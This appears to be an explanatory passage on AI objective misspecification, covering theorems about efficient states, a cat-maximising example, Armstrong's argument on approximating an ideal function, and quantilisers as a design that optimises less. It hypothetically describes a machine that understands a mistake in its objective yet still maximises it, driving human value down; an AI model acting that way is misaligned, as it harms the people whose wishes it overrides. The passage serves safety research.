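The machine serves cheap food, which is worth 100 to the owner instead of 180. It would never close the restaurant, because other plans are better on at least one attribute and worse on neither. The theorem generalises this to efficient states, where a state is efficient if no other possible state has more of one attribute without having less of another. Some machine of this kind will push human value down to a level η or below if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less to people. So getting the list of attributes right protects against losses that bring no gain on any attribute, but the worst efficient state can still be terrible. If happiness and the number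 of cats were the only attributes, a world with as many cats as possible and no happiness might be efficient.

These theorems prove that dangerous functions exist, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. The paper calls the function with the spike unnatural. The theorems also cover the case where optimising power grows without limit, and a weaker machine might never find the spike.

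Armstrong is more optimistic, arguing that even a poor approximation to his ideal function could avoid terrible outcomes. For instance, a machine might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. We can see that this conflicts with what people want, so a very intelligent machine could see it too. A commenter objected that Armstrong's method produces the function separately from the machine that pursues it, so the machine's intelligence is no evidence that the method works. Armstrong's point then depends on designers giving the machine the definition of the ideal function and having the machine do the approximating. If they instead give it a finished function that contains a mistake, the machine may understand the mistake and still maximise the function.

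The paper suggests considering designs that optimise less, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from some top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. If a quantiliser chose from the top 10% of a million plans, and one of those was a disastrous plan with a mistakenly high score, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking that plan. This protects well against an isolated error like the spike, but less well against wrong trade-offs, because a machine that gives too much weight to the number of meals will have cheap food in most of its top plans.
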